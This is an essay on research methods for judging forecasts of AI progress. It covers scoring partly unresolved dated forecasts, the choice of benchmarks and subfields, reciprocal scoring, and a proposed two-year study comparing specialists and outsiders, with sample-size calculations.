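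Accuracy comparisons can have wide margins of error even with many questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results of four successive Metaculus tournaments comparing AI systems with professional forecasters. The AI systems trailed by 9 to 20 points, with 95% intervals 17 to 21 points wide, one of which included zero. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 scored questions and still attributes some close differences to noise. The gap between a vision researcher and a language researcher is probably smaller than the 2024 gap between professionals and bots.

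### Dates that have not arrived

Many forecasts about AI give a date for an event, and at any given time some of those events haven't happened yet. The experts who helped Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw up a research agenda ranked checking such partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities.

Scoring only the events that have happened gives a biased answer. Suppose that in 2026 a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten milestones a median date of 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Three arrive by then. All three came before the median date, so the forecaster looks too cautious if we score only those three. Scoring all ten on the 30% forecast avoids this bias. Three Brier scores of 0.49 and seven of 0.09 average 0.21, the expected score for a calibrated 30% forecast. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses this kind of expected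 score as a benchmark for Metaculus questions, which helps separate hard questions from bad forecasts.

Evaluators can repeat the check at the end of 2029 and 2030. But a milestone that arrives in 2027 determines the result of every later check on it, so all checks on one milestone should count as a single outcome.

### Choosing questions, benchmarks and people

Specialists tend to suggest benchmarks their subfield is currently arguing about, which are not typical. It would be fairer to list every benchmark that meets fixed conditions and draw from the list at random. Each subfield should then have the same mix of question types and time spans, since *ForecastBench-Sim* found that difficulty varied with both.

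A saturated benchmark makes the in-field advantage look like zero, because everyone forecasts nearly the same score. A flawed benchmark can give researchers in the field an advantage that comes from knowing the test rather than the pace of AI. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a language researcher who knows this will forecast at most about 92%, while an outsider may say 98%. The organisers can remove this advantage by telling all forecasters about known faults.

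Organisers sometimes discover a fault in a question only after people have forecast. They then have to decide whether to score the old version, score a corrected one or drop the question. They should write the rule for this beforehand and let someone who hasn't seen the forecasts decide. People are most likely to look for faults when a score is surprising, so a loose rule would remove the most informative results.

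Assigning people to subfields is hard because researchers move between them and the same large models now handle text and images. When AI Impacts asked respondents in 2016 to name their area, many wrote only "machine learning". Publications from the past three years are a better guide. If 80% of a person's papers are on vision and 20% on language, *F* can be 0.8 for vision questions and 0.2 for language questions. A question about models that answer queries about images belongs partly to both subfields and is best analyzed separately.

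Assigning researchers to the wrong subfields makes the in-field advantage look smaller than it is. With two subfields and one researcher in five misassigned, a true advantage of 0.06 would appear as 0.036, because those researchers' in-field forecasts are counted as out-of-field and vice versa. The organisers should assign subfields before they see any scores, or they may be tempted to reclassify a vision researcher who turned out to be good at forecasting progress in language.

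### Scoring by agreement

A forecast for 2050 cannot be scored today. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, which is available within days.

In theory, if two teams must predict each other's forecasts but can't coordinate and don't know each other's quirks, each team's best strategy is to work out the truth and assume the other will do the same. For this to work, organisers must prevent collusion and lazy guessing, and each team must believe the other is trying to be right. The researchers who propose this method cite an earlier study in which predictions of other people's forecasts were often as accurate as direct predictions of events. That evidence comes from short-run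 forecasts, and they warn that agreement between teams may reflect a shared misconception.

Scoring teams on how well they predict each other's forecasts has a serious drawback for comparing subfields. A language researcher who knows that everyone else is wrong would lose points by saying so, yet a study of in-field forecasting is meant to measure that knowledge. A team of vision researchers asked to predict the forecasts of a team of language researchers could also score well by knowing that language researchers have a reputation for optimism. Randomly assigning researchers from different subfields to each team would avoid the second problem but not the first.

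Agreement scores, which measure how well researchers predict their colleagues' forecasts, are still worth collecting alongside ordinary accuracy scores. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest asking for predictions of both the outcome and other people's forecasts whenever the outcome is years away. If researchers also answered both versions of one-year questions, the organisers could check whether those who predict their colleagues' forecasts well also predict AI progress well. If they don't, their agreement about 2050 deserves little weight.

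### A study that could answer the question

The closest existing evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which includes only four questions on AI capabilities.

A better study could recruit 200 researchers, 50 each from vision, language, robotics and automated mathematics. They would forecast results one year ahead in five rounds, held every six months over two years. Each round would have eight questions per subfield, six on benchmark scores and two on practical results, such as whether a robot can do a set task in an unfamiliar kitchen. Each researcher would get three randomly chosen questions from every subfield, or 12 per round. Each question would receive about 75 forecasts, about 19 of them from researchers in that subfield. The organisers would publish their rules for "no change" and trend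 forecasts before each round, and would pay participants by Brier or quantile score.

This makes 160 questions, and whether they are enough depends on two numbers that nobody knows yet. The first is how much the in-field advantage varies from question to question. If its standard deviation is 0.15, a study needs about (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.06)² = 49 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.06 at the usual 5% significance level. The 2.8 is the standard multiplier for an 80% chance of detection at that level. Detecting an advantage of 0.03 would take 196 outcomes.

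The second number is the correlation between questions. The same surprises are likely to affect all eight questions on one subfield in one round. If the in-field advantages within such a block have a correlation of 0.3, and different blocks are independent, the 160 questions provide as much information as 160 / (1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 52, independent questions, just above the 49 required. At a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent is only about 36. Different blocks may also be correlated, because a new general-purpose model can improve results in vision, language and mathematics at once. The organisers should therefore use the first round as a pilot to estimate both numbers and be ready to add rounds, which would help much more than adding questions to the same round.

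The randomised test of cross-field review can run inside the same study. After everyone submits a sealed first forecast, the organisers would randomly assign researchers in each subfield to spend an hour revising alone, with a colleague from the same subfield, or with someone from another subfield. They would then compare the arms on how much individual forecasts improved and on how much the median forecast improved.

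When a vision researcher and a language researcher discuss a language benchmark, the vision researcher's forecast may improve simply because they adopt the specialist's number. A harder test is whether the language researcher's forecast also improves, and by more than it would after an hour with another language researcher. If only the outsiders improve, a policymaker could get the same benefit by asking the specialists directly.
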